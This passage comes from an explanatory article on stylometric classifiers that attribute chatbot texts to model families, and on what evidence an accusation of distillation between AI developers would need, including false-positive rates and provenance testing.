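| Grok-1 | 100% | none |
| Phi-4 | 99.3% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | OpenAI, 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.7% | OpenAI, 74.2% |

The option to disagree makes this method more informative than a classifier that must always pick a name. The result for Phi-4 contrasts with Sun and colleagues' experiment, in which a classifier without that option attributed most of Phi-4's texts to ChatGPT or DeepSeek. Grok-1 was an easier case because xAI released it as a base model with no chat training.

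Unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, though. On the 200,000 test texts, the three classifiers had error rates of about 1.6%, 0.6% and 2.4%. If their errors were independent, we would expect all three to be wrong on fewer than one text, but they gave the same wrong label to 234. They evidently rely on many of the same cues, so their agreement about DeepSeek-R1 shouldn't count as three separate findings. The paper doesn't name the classifiers' architectures, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

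Bitton and colleagues report only strong stylistic similarity, which they say raises questions about its causes. Copyleaks, however, advertises a "74.2% Stylistic Overlap" between DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's model on its home page. That figure is the share of DeepSeek-R1 texts that the classifiers, choosing among four labels, attributed to OpenAI, not how much the two models' writing overlaps. An article in Digital Journal quotes the 99.88% precision and credits the method with identifying texts from both known and unknown models. That precision applies only to the four families used in training and excludes texts on which the classifiers disagreed. The classifiers had no label for an unknown model, so they could not identify one.

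### What an accusation would need

Anyone who accuses a developer of distillation needs to know how often the test gives false positives. Measuring that rate requires recent chatbots known not to have learned from the suspected teacher, but Ko and colleagues had only two comparison models, both old. Even with no false positives on two suitable models, the rate could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 5% would require testing 59 such models with no false positives. That many may be hard to find because models now often learn from each other.

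If an accusation is about who wrote a particular text, the error rates must come from texts of the same genre, length and period, including texts that people have edited. High accuracy on the model releases a classifier was trained on isn't enough, because accuracy can fall on later releases, as it did for ATLAS.

Using many passages reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct a bias. With 2,000 texts, the sampling error on a share of 90.6% is about one percentage point, but the share could be just as high if both models had learned from the same data.

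The candidate list also has to be long and allow for several sources or none. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for finding the models that another was built from, for example by fine-tuning. It tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If so, it records that candidate as a likely source and repeats the test on the rest. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, it found both in 96% of cases and named 2.1 models on average. However, its guarantee limits the risk of missing a true source, and an accused developer needs a limit on the risk of being wrongly named. The test also assumes that unrelated candidates are equally close to the model in question, which may not hold for chatbots that share training data.

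According to Rawat and colleagues, model providers detect distillation mainly from their own records, such as request metadata and links between IP addresses. These records can show that someone collected a model's answers in bulk, which a similarity in style can't.
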